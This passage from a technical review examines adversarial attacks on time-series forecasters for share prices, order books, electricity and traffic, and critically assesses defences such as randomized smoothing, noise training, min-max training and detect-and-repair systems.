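The share data are daily prices of companies in the S&P 500 index from 1990 to 2000. The network reads 241 prices and forecasts the next 10. Dang-Nhu and colleagues measured the size of the change relative to the prices:

$$\|\delta\|_x=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{241}\left(\frac{\delta_i}{x_i}\right)^2}$$

A budget of $\varepsilon=0.016$ lets the attacker change one price by 1.6%, or ten prices by 0.51% each, or 100 prices by 0.16% each.

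In one test, a trading strategy used the forecasts to buy the ten shares with the highest predicted ten-day return and bet against the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, it gained just under 1% over ten days. The attack began to have an effect at a perturbation budget of about 0.01 and caused a financial loss at 0.016. Another test turned each forecast into a decision to buy or sell. At a budget of 0.1, the reparametrization attack succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack. In a variant where the forecaster also received the price ten days ahead, the reparametrization attack succeeded about 80% of the time, and results without that information were reportedly very similar.

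The electricity forecaster uses one week of hourly values (168) to forecast the next 24 hours. The attack aimed to raise or lower the forecast for the 18th hour by half. At a budget of $\varepsilon=1.0$, it lowered that forecast by at least 20% in 70% of samples. Raising the forecast was harder. At a budget of 0.8, attacks lowered the median forecast by 20% but raised it by only about 15%.

Dividing a budget by the square root of the number of inputs gives the change per step if the attacker spreads it evenly.

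| Data | Budget $\varepsilon$ | Even change per step | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | 0.01 | 0.064% | First effects |
| Shares | 0.016 | 0.10% | Financial loss for the trading strategy |
| Shares | 0.1 | 0.64% | About 80% of buy or sell attacks succeed |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 7.7% | Forecast at least 20% lower in 70% of samples |

The electricity budget is therefore about 120 times as large per step as the smallest one that affected the share price forecasts. The 7.7% is slightly uncertain, because Dang-Nhu and colleagues define the relative norm for share prices but don't specify a norm for electricity. The network divides each window by its average, so if they used the ordinary Euclidean norm on those scaled values, the change is 7.7% of average consumption instead of 7.7% of each reading.

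The electricity result is less striking than it looks, because the attacker doesn't have to spread the change evenly. Consider a forecaster that averages consumption at the same hour on the previous seven days. With a budget of 1.0 in the relative norm, an attacker can lower each of those seven readings by 38%, which also lowers the forecast by 38%. The neural network isn't obviously more fragile than this simple average. Random changes of the same total size would typically move the average by only about 3%, so a random-noise baseline would have been informative, but Dang-Nhu and colleagues don't report one.

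These attacks show that randomness inside a forecaster offers little protection. Testing the models with the score-function estimator alone would have overestimated their robustness, much as gradient masking made defences for image classifiers look stronger than they were. Yoon and colleagues later used the reparametrization attack to test smoothing as a defence.

### What the buy, sell or uncertain rule measures

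To measure the attack's success rate on shares, Dang-Nhu and colleagues turned each forecast into a label. They set a threshold $\tau$ at the average ten-day return of all shares and computed a 95% confidence interval for the forecast return. The label is "buy" if the whole interval lies above $\tau$, "sell" if it lies below, and "uncertain" if it contains $\tau$. They tried to turn every "buy" or "uncertain" into "sell", and every "sell" or "uncertain" into "buy".

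With this threshold, the labels are roughly balanced between buying and selling, and many forecasts probably lie close to the boundary. In the trading test, Dang-Nhu and colleagues shrank the true returns to a tenth of their size to match the range of the network's predictions. So if true returns typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points, the forecasts differ from it by only about half a point. An attack that moves a forecast from half a point above $\tau$ to half a point below could turn "buy" into "sell". But if the forecast was unbiased before the attack, this shift raises the RMSE only from 5 points to about 5.1. The same attack could therefore change nearly 100% of the labels while increasing the forecast error by only 2%.

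The success rate also depends on how many futures the network samples, because the confidence interval measures the error from averaging a limited number of samples and has little to do with how uncertain the share price is. With 10,000 samples, the interval was about 1 percentage point wide. With 100 samples, it would be ten times as wide, and an attack that hit its target exactly would still fail, because the target was only 3 points from $\tau$ and the interval would extend 5 points either way. With a million samples, almost no forecast would be "uncertain", and nearly any shift across $\tau$ would count as a success.

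Pooling the labels also hides the difference between turning "uncertain" into "buy" and turning "sell" into "buy". The first needs a smaller perturbation, and each uncertain share counts twice, once in each direction. Separate success rates for the two kinds of change would show how often the attack reversed a decision.

### Could a trader make these changes?

Dang-Nhu and colleagues present the attack as market manipulation by a trader who moves prices only by buying and selling. A trader would find it very difficult to make the changes they computed. Most of the 241 input prices are months old and already on public record, so a manipulator would have to start almost a year in advance, without knowing the later prices that determine which changes work. Real trades might also affect the price over the next ten days, whereas the experiment leaves future prices unchanged.

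The attack on the trading strategy also uses the true future returns to decide which forecasts to raise and which to lower. An attacker who didn't know these returns could still swap the ten shares the network ranks highest with the ten it ranks lowest, which would turn an average gain of just under 1% into a loss of the same size. To cause larger losses, the attacker would need some ability to predict the market.

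Financial models that use transaction records may be easier to attack than those that use price series. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, reports that attacks on price series spread small changes over many time steps, while attacks on transaction records can succeed by changing a few records.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) looked for changes to the input that a trader could make by placing orders in the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell a share. The networks they attacked take one minute of order-book data, condensed into an average price weighted by the number of shares on offer at each price, and predict whether that average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. An attacker can shift the average by adding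 offers that few people are likely to accept because they are far from the current price.

The simulation keeps each order in the book until a trade takes place at its price. The attacker could place orders worth at most $100,000, while the random-noise baseline used random orders worth more than $2 million. The table shows the accuracy of three models. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Share | Model | No attack | Random orders | Chosen orders |
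| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% |
| Ford | Feedforward network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% |
| Nvidia | Feedforward network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% |

The choice of orders clearly matters for Ford, and the results for General Electric were similar. For these two companies, the successful attacks needed 10,000 to 35,000 dollars of capital on average, and their orders made up less than 1% of the shares on offer. The attacks cost less than a dollar on average, before fees, because few of the orders led to a trade. But the models were barely better than guessing before the attack, so many of their predictions were probably close to a boundary.

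Nvidia was harder to attack because a share cost about 180 dollars, compared with 9 for Ford, and fewer shares were traded. An attacker can only order whole shares, so the smallest possible change was larger relative to the order book. Rounding usually isn't such an obstacle in attacks on image classifiers, because one brightness step is tiny.

Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is unrealistic because the attacker knows the model, the correct answer and the whole minute of trading in advance. They therefore computed a universal perturbation, a fixed sequence of orders that should work on almost any minute. They built it using past data and one model, then tested it on other models. Among Ford inputs that the LSTM had classified correctly and that were outside the target class, a sequence built for the feedforward network fooled the LSTM on 40%, and one built for the linear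 model on 31%. The LSTM was the most robust to the direct attack but the most vulnerable to transferred ones, so its apparent robustness was probably due to gradient masking.

Some of the sequences are easy to interpret. To suggest a falling price, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. This resembles spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel to fake supply or demand. Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since 2010. The test also used recorded data, so other traders couldn't react to the fake orders.

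### Tampering with the price feed

An attacker who can alter the data before it reaches the victim doesn't need to trade. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020), the attacker is a dishonest broker, or a hacker who has broken into the broker's systems or intercepts the data feed. The victim's network reads 25 minutes of prices and predicts whether the price will rise or fall over the next five minutes. The attacker computes one fixed pattern of changes from three days of past data and adds it to every later 25-minute window.

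The pattern changed prices by about 0.02%, yet it made the networks predict a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Random changes of the same size shifted that figure by at most 2 percentage points. The pattern kept working for weeks, although less well during a week of sharp market falls. It also transferred between three network designs with almost no loss of effectiveness, but all three were trained on the same data and used the same code to prepare their inputs.

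These numbers exaggerate the difference between the attack and random noise. Half the test samples were real rises, and the networks seem to have predicted a rise about half the time before the attack, so the attack increased the share of predicted rises by about 42 points, to 92%. It reversed 40% to 44% of predictions, about two and a half times as many as noise, which reversed 16% to 18%. (The group calls this figure a misclassification rate, but the networks were already wrong about a third of the time, so it must count changed predictions.) Nearly all the attack's reversals were in the direction the attacker wanted, while noise reversed predictions in both directions, and these mostly cancel out in the percentage of predicted rises.

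A change of 0.02% is also larger than it sounds. It is about a quarter of a share's typical move in one minute, which is about 0.08% if the share typically moves by 1.5% over a trading day of 390 minutes and its moves are independent. With the same typical daily move of 1.5%, the budget of 0.1 in the daily share price experiment allows an even change of a little over 40% of that move.

Nehemya and colleagues found no good defence within the network. A detector trained on the attack raised too many false alarms. Adversarial training cut the predicted rises from over 90% to around 70%, but accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%, which leaves a trader with little advantage over guessing. Their simplest suggestion is to buy the same data from several brokers and discard prices that don't match. Comparing feeds would expose this attack but not the one by Goldblum and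 colleagues, whose fake orders are real entries in the order book and so appear in every feed.

Luszczynski (2025) attacked N-HiTS, a more modern forecaster, in *Targeted Manipulation*, an undergraduate research project at the University of Toronto. The network reads 100 days of prices and forecasts the next 20, and the attacker may change each price by up to 2% of the share's median price. BIM raised the average percentage error from 3.8% to 5.7%. The same budget would add about as much error, 1.9 points, to a forecaster that repeats the last price.

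Luszczynski's own attacks try to change the slope of the forecast, since a false upward trend could persuade someone to buy. One of them more than doubled the slope of the line of best fit through the forecasts, from 0.022 to 0.050, while raising the average percentage error only from 3.8% to 4.3%. A check based on forecast error would probably miss it. A network trained to recognise the altered prices was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, Luszczynski does not compare the attacks with random noise, and the attacker needs full access to the model. Luszczynski suggests that malware on the victim's computer could provide that access, but an attacker who can rewrite the forecasting software could replace the forecast directly.

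## Forecasting many series at once: indirect attacks and defences

Most of the attacks on forecasters so far altered past values of the series being forecast, which is also where a defender would look first. When a forecaster uses many series together, an attacker can leave the target series alone and alter the others. Mode and Hoque's attack on household power may already have worked this way, since they seem to have altered voltage and current but not past active power. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, studied such indirect attacks systematically and tested defences against them. In their example, an attacker misleads the forecast for one share by trading in others.

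### Spoiling a forecast through other series

Let $x$ hold the past values of all the series, $z$ their future values and $\delta$ the attacker's change. The attack looks for

$$\min_\delta \big\|\mathbb{E}[\chi(z)\mid x+\delta]-t_{\text{adv}}\big\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{i,t}|\delta_{i,t}|\le\varepsilon,\quad s(\delta)\le\kappa,\quad \delta^{\mathcal I}=0$$

The function $\chi$ selects the forecast under attack, and $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the value the attacker wants it to take. Under the three conditions, the attacker can change each reading by at most $\varepsilon$ and alter at most $\kappa$ series, counted by $s(\delta)$, but cannot change the target series $\mathcal I$.

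Finding the best $\kappa$ series exactly would mean searching through combinations of series, so Liu and colleagues use two approximations. The deterministic attack runs PGD on all the series, adds up the absolute changes in each one, keeps the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals and undoes the rest. The probabilistic attack learns a probability of altering each series and draws the changes at random from a learned normal distribution. Its limit of $\kappa$ altered series holds only on average.

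They attacked DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that forecasts several series jointly, in this case ten. The data were hourly lane occupancy on San Francisco roads (Traffic), hourly electricity use by customer, half-hourly taxi rides in New York and daily views of Wikipedia pages. They tried both to halve and to double the forecast for the last step of the horizon, and recorded the larger of the two errors.

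They measured error with the weighted quantile loss, which compares nine quantiles of the forecast with the true value and divides the result by the size of the true value. Lower scores are better. For a positive series, a forecaster that always predicts zero scores exactly 1.

| Other series altered | Electricity, deterministic | Electricity, probabilistic | Traffic, deterministic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
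| None | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 |
| Up to 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 |
| Up to 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.215 |
| Up to 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 |
| All | 0.828 | 1.032 | 0.464 |

On the electricity data, the deterministic attack raised the error by 20% when it altered one other customer's readings and doubled the error when it altered five. When the probabilistic attack altered all the other customers' readings, the forecast was slightly worse than predicting zero. On Traffic, altering one or three series made the forecasts slightly better. The attacker tries to halve or double the forecast without knowing the true value, so a small shift in the forecast can correct an error by accident. The taxi results are hard to interpret because the forecaster scored 1.21 before any attack, which is already worse than predicting zero.

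The deterministic attack probably understates the danger when the attacker can alter only a few series. Suppose that raising any one of nine series by 10 kW raises the target forecast by 1 kW, and the attacker wants to raise the forecast by 9 kW. The search may raise all nine series by 10 kW. If the attacker can keep only one of those changes, the forecast rises by 1 kW, although a budget of 50 kW would have let the attacker raise it by 5 kW through that series alone. In the printed algorithm, the search may also change the target's own past, and the attack loses the effect of those changes at the end. The probabilistic attack accounts for the restrictions from the start, which may be why it did more damage on electricity. But its printed steps don't enforce the limit $\varepsilon$ on the random changes, so it may also have been free to make larger changes.

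A budget of half the largest past value is very large by the standards of image attacks. Taken literally, the definition sets one limit for all ten series, so if the largest customer peaks at 1,000 kW, the attacker can add 500 kW to the readings of a customer who normally uses 50 kW.

One of their tests partly serves as a random-noise baseline. They used a separate single-series forecaster to alter one customer's readings so as to spoil that customer's own forecast, then gave the altered readings to DeepVAR. The error for the target customer rose from 0.288 to 0.322, compared with 0.390 when they designed the change to mislead the target's forecast. So about a third of the damage came from altering the readings heavily, without designing the change to affect the target.

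A forecaster that uses only the target's own past is immune to indirect attacks. Using other series is worth the risk only if they improve the forecast, and it isn't obvious that one electricity customer's past consumption helps much in predicting another's. Comparing the clean accuracy of the joint forecaster with that of a single-series one would test this. If they are equally accurate, the joint forecaster's dependence on the other series exposes it to indirect attacks without improving its forecasts.

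### Few series and few pixels

Liu and colleagues took the idea for their deterministic attack from Croce and Hein's work on sparse attacks on images, in which the attacker changes only a few pixels. A series is a much larger part of the input than a pixel. DeepVAR read 96 past values of each electricity series, so changing one series out of ten alters 96 values, or 10% of the input. The equivalent in a CIFAR-10 picture is changing about three columns of pixels by up to half the maximum brightness, which anyone would notice.

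Limiting the number of series an attacker can change makes more practical sense than limiting the number of pixels. An image's pixels usually arrive in one file, so anyone who can change one can change them all. Readings from ten customers come from ten meters, and an attacker may have access to only two. The limit on series therefore reflects the attacker's access, whereas a pixel limit mostly reflects what people might notice. The closest image equivalent to an indirect attack would be changing only the background of a photograph so that the network mislabels the animal in front.

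### Sensors on a road network

Traffic forecasters often treat the road network as a graph and combine each sensor's past readings with those of the sensors it is linked to. Fan Liu, Hao Liu and Wenzhao Jiang attacked such forecasters in *Practical adversarial attacks on spatiotemporal traffic forecasting models* (2022). *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists that paper among the extensions of gradient attacks from images to time series.

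A graph restricts where an indirect attack can come from. Suppose a forecaster predicts the next speed at a sensor as half its current speed plus a quarter of the speed at each of the two neighbouring sensors on the road. Raising one neighbour's reading by 10 km/h raises the next forecast by 2.5 km/h. The same change at a sensor two links away has no effect on the next forecast and raises the one after it by only about 0.6 km/h. Only a few sensors are therefore useful for spoiling a single forecast, but an attacker who wants to spoil many would look for a busy junction, because a sensor there is a neighbour to several others.

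Some of this sensitivity is correct, because traffic jams spread from one stretch of road to the next, and a forecaster needs data from neighbouring roads to predict that spread. The same physical links also help a defender, because a sensor that reports a jam while all its neighbours report free-flowing traffic is suspicious.

### What smoothing can guarantee

For an image classifier, randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added, and returns the most common label. Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies that get that label, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Yoon and colleagues build on a result from image classification that limits how much an attack can change $p$. An attack of Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$,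 whatever the network.

If 90% of the noisy copies get the label "panda", then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$. The label keeps its majority until this value reaches zero, so no change shorter than $1.28\,\sigma$ can alter it. With noise of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the guaranteed length is 0.32. (In practice one estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.)

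The same result covers an average forecast with a known range, because dividing by the range rescales it to between 0 and 1. Suppose forecasts always lie between 0 and 100 kW, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 kW, and an attacker changes each of 84 readings by 1 kW. The attack has a length of $\sqrt{84}\approx9.2$ kW, so a smoothed forecast of 50 kW can rise to at most $100\,\Phi(0.92)\approx82$ kW. This guarantee is weak because it has to hold for every forecaster with that range, including very erratic ones. A forecaster that averaged the 84 readings would move by at most 1 kW.

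For probabilistic forecasts, Yoon and colleagues apply the result to the probability $G(r)$ that the smoothed forecast is at most $r$, for every value $r$. They measure the movement of the whole distribution by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ and prove that, for very small attacks,

$$\frac{W_1}{\|\delta\|_2}\;\le\;\frac1\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))\big)\,dr$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. A further result covers attacks of any size, with a looser constant, if the forecaster's mean and variance are bounded.

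If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation $s$, the integral in the formula equals $s$, and the forecast is guaranteed to move by at most $s/\sigma$ times the length of the attack. For a forecaster that extends the straight line through the last two values, the noise alone gives the 24-step forecast a standard deviation of about $34.7\,\sigma$, so the forecast can move by at most about 34.7 times the attack's length. An attacker with a Euclidean budget can reach this bound exactly.

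Smoothing does not protect a linear forecaster. The noise has an average of zero, so averaging a weighted sum over noisy copies of the input returns the same weighted sum. Smoothing can help only where the network is nonlinear within the range of the noise. In classification, smoothing guarantees that the label stays the same within some distance of the input. For a forecast, it guarantees only a limit on how fast the output changes as the input changes, and the user has to decide whether that limit is acceptable.

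Liu and colleagues extend smoothing to $d$ series at once and prove that no probability $G(r)$ changes by more than $\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|/\sigma$. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with ten series and their noise level of 10% of each reading, the bound is informative only for attacks with a relative length below 0.032. Their own attack has a relative length of at least 4.9 if it uses its full budget on the 96 readings of a single series. Comparing the two noise distributions directly removes the factor $\sqrt d$ and gives a bound of about $0.4\,\|\delta\|/\sigma$ for any number of series, but this bound also exceeds 1 for an attack that large. Any evidence that smoothing gave protection in their experiments therefore has to come from the measured errors rather than the proof.

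### Training with noise

Smoothing works better if the network was trained on noisy inputs, so Yoon and colleagues also trained DeepAR on series with 10% random noise added to each value. They attacked all the versions with the method of Dang-Nhu and colleagues, using the same relative norm. The table gives the next-step forecast error as a fraction of the true values. A budget of 1.0 lets the attacker change each of 96 readings by about 10%, which makes the attack roughly the same size as the training noise. M4-Daily is a set of daily series from a forecasting competition.

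| Data | Budget | Ordinary training | Smoothing | Noise training | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange rates | 0 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Exchange rates | 1.0 | 0.284 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.124 |
| M4-Daily | 0 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| M4-Daily | 1.0 | 0.398 | 0.369 | 0.247 | 0.236 |
| Traffic | 0 | 0.146 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.186 |
| Traffic | 1.0 | 0.561 | 0.489 | 0.548 | 0.520 |
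| Electricity | 0 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 0.555 | 0.558 | 0.402 | 0.403 |

Noise training clearly reduced the damage on three of the four datasets. That is a real difference from the digit classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues, which gained almost nothing from training on noise as large as the attack. The linear case suggests why it works for forecasts. If a forecaster computes $w^\top x$ and someone adds noise $\nu$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its training inputs, the expected squared error is

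$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w^\top(x+\nu))^2\big]=(y-w^\top x)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$$

The extra term penalises the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which determines how far an attacker with a Euclidean budget can move the forecast.

Noise training also often improved accuracy when there was no attack, which Yoon and colleagues had not expected. Averaged over the whole forecast horizon, the error fell from 0.075 to 0.067 on electricity, from 0.131 to 0.127 on traffic and from 0.024 to 0.018 on exchange rates. They link this to earlier findings that noise in training helps networks generalise.

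The table shows that noise training doesn't help at every step. For next-day forecasts, it raised the clean error from 0.008 to 0.013 on exchange rates and by half on M4-Daily. Exchange rates usually move by much less than 10% a day, so the latest value is an excellent forecast for the next day, but a network trained on values with 10% noise learns to rely on it less. At the end of the horizon, where the latest value is less useful, noise training reduced the error on both datasets.

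Even the undefended DeepAR was less fragile on exchange rates than the simplest forecaster, which repeats the latest rate. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can change the latest rate, and therefore the simplest forecaster's prediction, by 20%. The undefended DeepAR's error under that attack was 6.8%.

Smoothing gave less protection and did more harm to accuracy on clean data. On Traffic, it raised the ordinary network's clean error by a third and helped only at attack budgets of 0.4 and above. On electricity, with less noise, it had almost no effect. The group computed both the attack and the forecasts from 100 sampled futures for each baseline and smoothed model, which suggests that the attacker knew about the smoothing and computed gradients through it. That would be a fair test, though 100 samples give a noisy gradient, and Popovic and colleagues warned that defences based on random noise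 can hide gradient masking.

Yoon and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no gradients and fakes only the newest reading. Doubling the latest exchange rate changed the ordinary network's later forecasts by 15% and the noise-trained network's by 3.6%. But the noise-trained network was less steady when the newest reading was genuine, changing its earlier forecasts by 1.2%, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary network.

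### Training against the attack

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the worst changes an attacker can find. Liu and colleagues' version, min-max training, uses the probabilistic attack. It alternates between updating the attack to increase the forecast error and updating the forecaster to assign a higher probability to the true future despite the attack. The defender doesn't know which series the attacker will target or how many the attacker can alter, so the simulated attack may alter any series, with $\kappa$ set to 5.

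The table compares the defences without an attack and under the deterministic attack on all the other series. Here the smoothed network had also been trained with noise.

| Data | Attack | No defence | Noise training | Smoothing | Min-max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | No | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic | Yes | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity | No | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
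| Electricity | Yes | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Wikipedia | No | 0.165 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| Wikipedia | Yes | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

Min-max training worked very well on Traffic and Wikipedia but hardly at all on Electricity. It made forecasts on clean Wikipedia data about 40% worse, whereas every defence improved forecasts on clean Traffic and Electricity data. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the reported spread on Electricity is about half the size of the errors.

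For image classifiers, robustness has nearly always reduced accuracy, by about 8 percentage points on clean pictures for Mądry and colleagues' network. Forecasters probably appear to escape this trade-off because the undefended ones were overfitting, so almost any regularisation would have helped them. A fair comparison would use an undefended forecaster tuned equally carefully with ordinary methods, such as a direct penalty on large weights. The defended forecasters might well be less accurate than that baseline.

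Whether a defence helps also depends on the error measure. On the electricity data, under the deterministic attack on all other series, min-max training reduced the quantile loss from 0.83 to 0.75 but raised the percentage error of the average forecast from 101% to 125%. The defence would therefore slightly help someone who uses the whole forecast distribution but hurt someone who uses only the average. Under the probabilistic attack on up to five series, which resembles the training attack, the same defence reduced the percentage error from 121% to 70%.

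The attacks on the defended forecasters also seem to have been too weak. On electricity, the probabilistic attack raised the min-max forecaster's error to 0.81 when it could alter three series, but only to 0.53 when it could alter five. An attacker allowed to alter five series can alter just three, so the true worst case for five is at least about 0.81, not far below the undefended forecaster's 0.91. Damage that falls when the attacker can alter more series resembles one of Athalye and colleagues' symptoms of gradient masking, although random variation between runs could explain part of it. Liu and colleagues define the attack on whatever trained forecaster it is given, so the attacker presumably used the defended network's own gradients. A fair test needs those gradients, but they aren't enough if the search fails to find the worst changes.

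### Attackers who must avoid an alarm

Anand and Pappas (2026) limit the attacker with an alarm instead of a fixed budget. They argue that real attackers care more about being caught than about the norm of a change. Their forecaster, Spacetime, is a state space model, which updates an internal state at every step. The attack takes PGD steps until the next one would trigger the alarm. Adversarial training then fine-tunes the forecaster on the attacked inputs, paired with the correct future values.

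They tried two detectors on the electricity data. One is a small convolutional network that compresses and reconstructs a window, then raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. The other raises an alarm when the forecast error is too large. For comparison, they trained against an attacker with a fixed size limit. The clean MAE before fine-tuning was 48.2 kW.

| Attacker's limit | Clean MAE | Length of attack | Attacked MAE | Attacked MAE per unit length | Added MAE per unit length |
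| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction alarm | 46.4 | 634 | 224.9 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Error alarm | 46.2 | 236 | 107.9 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Fixed size | 46.4 | 397 | 153.9 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Anand and Pappas report that training with a detector reduces the attacked MAE by up to 10%. That figure compares 0.35 with 0.39, which are the MAEs divided by the size of the attack. The MAE itself was 46% higher with the reconstruction alarm than with the fixed limit, because the alarm let a larger attack through. Dividing by attack size also favours large attacks, because the attacked MAE includes about 46 kW of error that is present without an attack. Subtracting that error, as the last column does, reverses the ranking and shows the three forecasters to be about equally robust.

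The error alarm looks like the better detector for a grid operator. It gave two or three false alarms a year, while the reconstruction alarm gave four or five a month, and it still held the attack to half the damage. Much of that protection follows from the alarm's threshold. The alarm goes off when the 12 hourly errors have a Euclidean length above 400 kW, so an attack that avoids it can't raise the MAE above 115 kW. The attack reached 108 kW. But the operator can't compute the forecast errors until the 12 hours have passed, and may already have acted on the forecast by then.

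On three further datasets, fine-tuning against the reconstruction alarm changed the clean error by between −31% and +6%. The largest improvement was on river flow, where the clean MAE fell from 10.6 to 7.4 and the attacked MAE from 12.1 to 10.1. The attack added 1.4 to the MAE before fine-tuning and 2.7 after it, so the attacked error fell only because the clean error did.

Anand and Pappas also describe an attack that needs no access to the forecaster. It assumes the forecast is roughly proportional to the input, so raising every past reading by 10% raises the forecast by about 10%. The attacker scales the whole window until the forecast error is just below the alarm threshold. If the forecasts were perfect and demand stayed near 740 kW, the attacker would raise every reading by about 16%. The attacker still has to know the threshold and the true future values, which is a strong assumption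 for someone without access to the model.

They report that this attack causes at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step. That figure may come from the river flow data, where the MAE was 12.43 under the scaling attack and 8.89 under PGD, a difference equal to 33% of the clean error. On San Francisco traffic, the scaling attack produced almost four times the error of PGD. But PGD was a weak baseline here. It moved the MAE for daily births in the United States only from 379.1 to 379.5, and on river flow the error under PGD was lower than the reported clean error. On the electricity data, the scaling attack did about as well as PGD with small and moderate steps.

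This is the only defence here designed from the start against an attacker who knows both the forecaster and the alarm. The attack could still be stronger, because it stops at the first step that would set off the alarm instead of looking for a direction that would not.

### Detecting and repairing altered readings

A detector that only rejects suspicious inputs leaves the operator without a forecast. Shi and colleagues therefore try to repair what they reject. Their system surrounds a pretrained forecaster for electricity demand without changing it, and works as follows:

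1. It splits the window in two and forecasts the later part from the earlier part, which gives a forecast error it can compute immediately.
2. Six small networks each judge a different kind of evidence, such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast or the error from step 1, and a seventh decides whether to accept the window.
3. For a rejected window, it looks up the most similar clean window from the same customer's history.
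4. It splits the rejected window into slow and fast fluctuations with a wavelet transform and shrinks the fast ones, using the clean window to decide by how much.
5. If no clean window is similar enough, it skips the repair and falls back on a simple persistence forecast.

The detector's best version had an F1 score above 0.91 on all three datasets and against both attacks tested. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught. Other versions scored as low as 0.78. Half the test windows were attacks, so calling every window an attack would have scored 0.67. In one comparison, the best version caught 96% of attacks and wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean windows. Real attacks are much rarer than in these tests, and if one window in a thousand were an attack, about 96% of the detector's alarms would be false.

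The attacks also seem to have been easy to spot. Shi and colleagues measure the difference between the clean and attacked windows by relative squared error, which would be 1 if the attacked window were a flat line at the clean window's average. On a dataset of regional demand in the United States, the attacked windows scored 2.4 for one attack and 11.5 for the other. A score of 2.4 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.6 standard deviations per reading, which is 16 times the limit that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set for time series classifiers.

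Repair reduced the relative squared error of the inputs by 35% to 83%. On the two regional datasets, the repaired windows still had an error between 1.6 and 1.9, so on average they were further from the original readings than a flat line. The forecasts improved by 9% to 89%, depending on the forecaster, the data and the attack.

Unlike adversarial training, a defence like this leaves the forecaster's accuracy unchanged on every window the detector accepts, but it can make forecasts worse on clean windows that the detector rejects by mistake. With the check in step 5, 2.1% of repairs made the forecast noticeably worse, compared with 5.4% without it. During rare events the share rose to 9.7%, even though the system then attempted only 55% of repairs. As with the heatwave problem, unusual but genuine demand looks like tampering, and it occurs in the hours when an operator most needs the forecast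 to respond.

Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. However, they ran two existing attacks without adapting either to get past the detector or the repair. An attacker with this knowledge might avoid rapid fluctuations and make the readings drift slowly upwards over several days. The repair is designed to preserve slow changes because they also occur in real demand.

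## Pretrained forecasting models under attack

Most of the forecasters in the experiments so far were trained on the same dataset that the attackers later used to test them. A pretrained forecaster is trained on a very large collection of series from many fields, and its users then apply it to their own series without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. In the usual test, as Red Hat Research Quarterly describes it, the model is given a stretch of history from a dataset it was not trained on and predicts what comes next. Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai are all evaluated on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 such tests.

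Pretraining makes forecasting models easier to attack. Anyone can download their published parameters and use them in a white-box attack without breaking into a system. A weakness in one model could also affect everyone who uses it.

### Six models and one score

Zhang and colleagues attacked six pretrained models on eight GIFT-Eval datasets, which cover traffic, cloud computing, electricity demand, transformer temperatures, sales, weather, solar power and US births. In the main tests, each model forecasts up to 48 steps from 128 past values. The figures here come from the first version of their paper, published in May 2025 and revised that December.

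Their white-box attack is PGD with 300 steps. Their main black-box attack, SimBA, only needs to see forecasts:

1. Pick a pattern at random from a fixed list, such as a change to a single reading or a short burst.
2. Add a little of the pattern to the input. If the forecast gets worse, keep the change.
3. If it doesn't, subtract the pattern instead, and keep that if it makes the forecast worse.
4. If neither helps, leave the input alone and move on to the next pattern.

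A third attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing the readings slightly and measuring how the forecast changes. It did the least damage, possibly because it had only 500 queries. Moving each of 128 readings up and down takes 256 queries, so 500 queries are enough for about two full gradients.

Zhang and colleagues score an untargeted attack by the relative error deviation (RED):

$$\text{RED}=\frac{E_{\text{attacked}}-E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}$$

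$E$ is the mean absolute error divided by the average size of the series, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A RED of 0 means the attack did not change the error, and a RED of 1 means it doubled the error.

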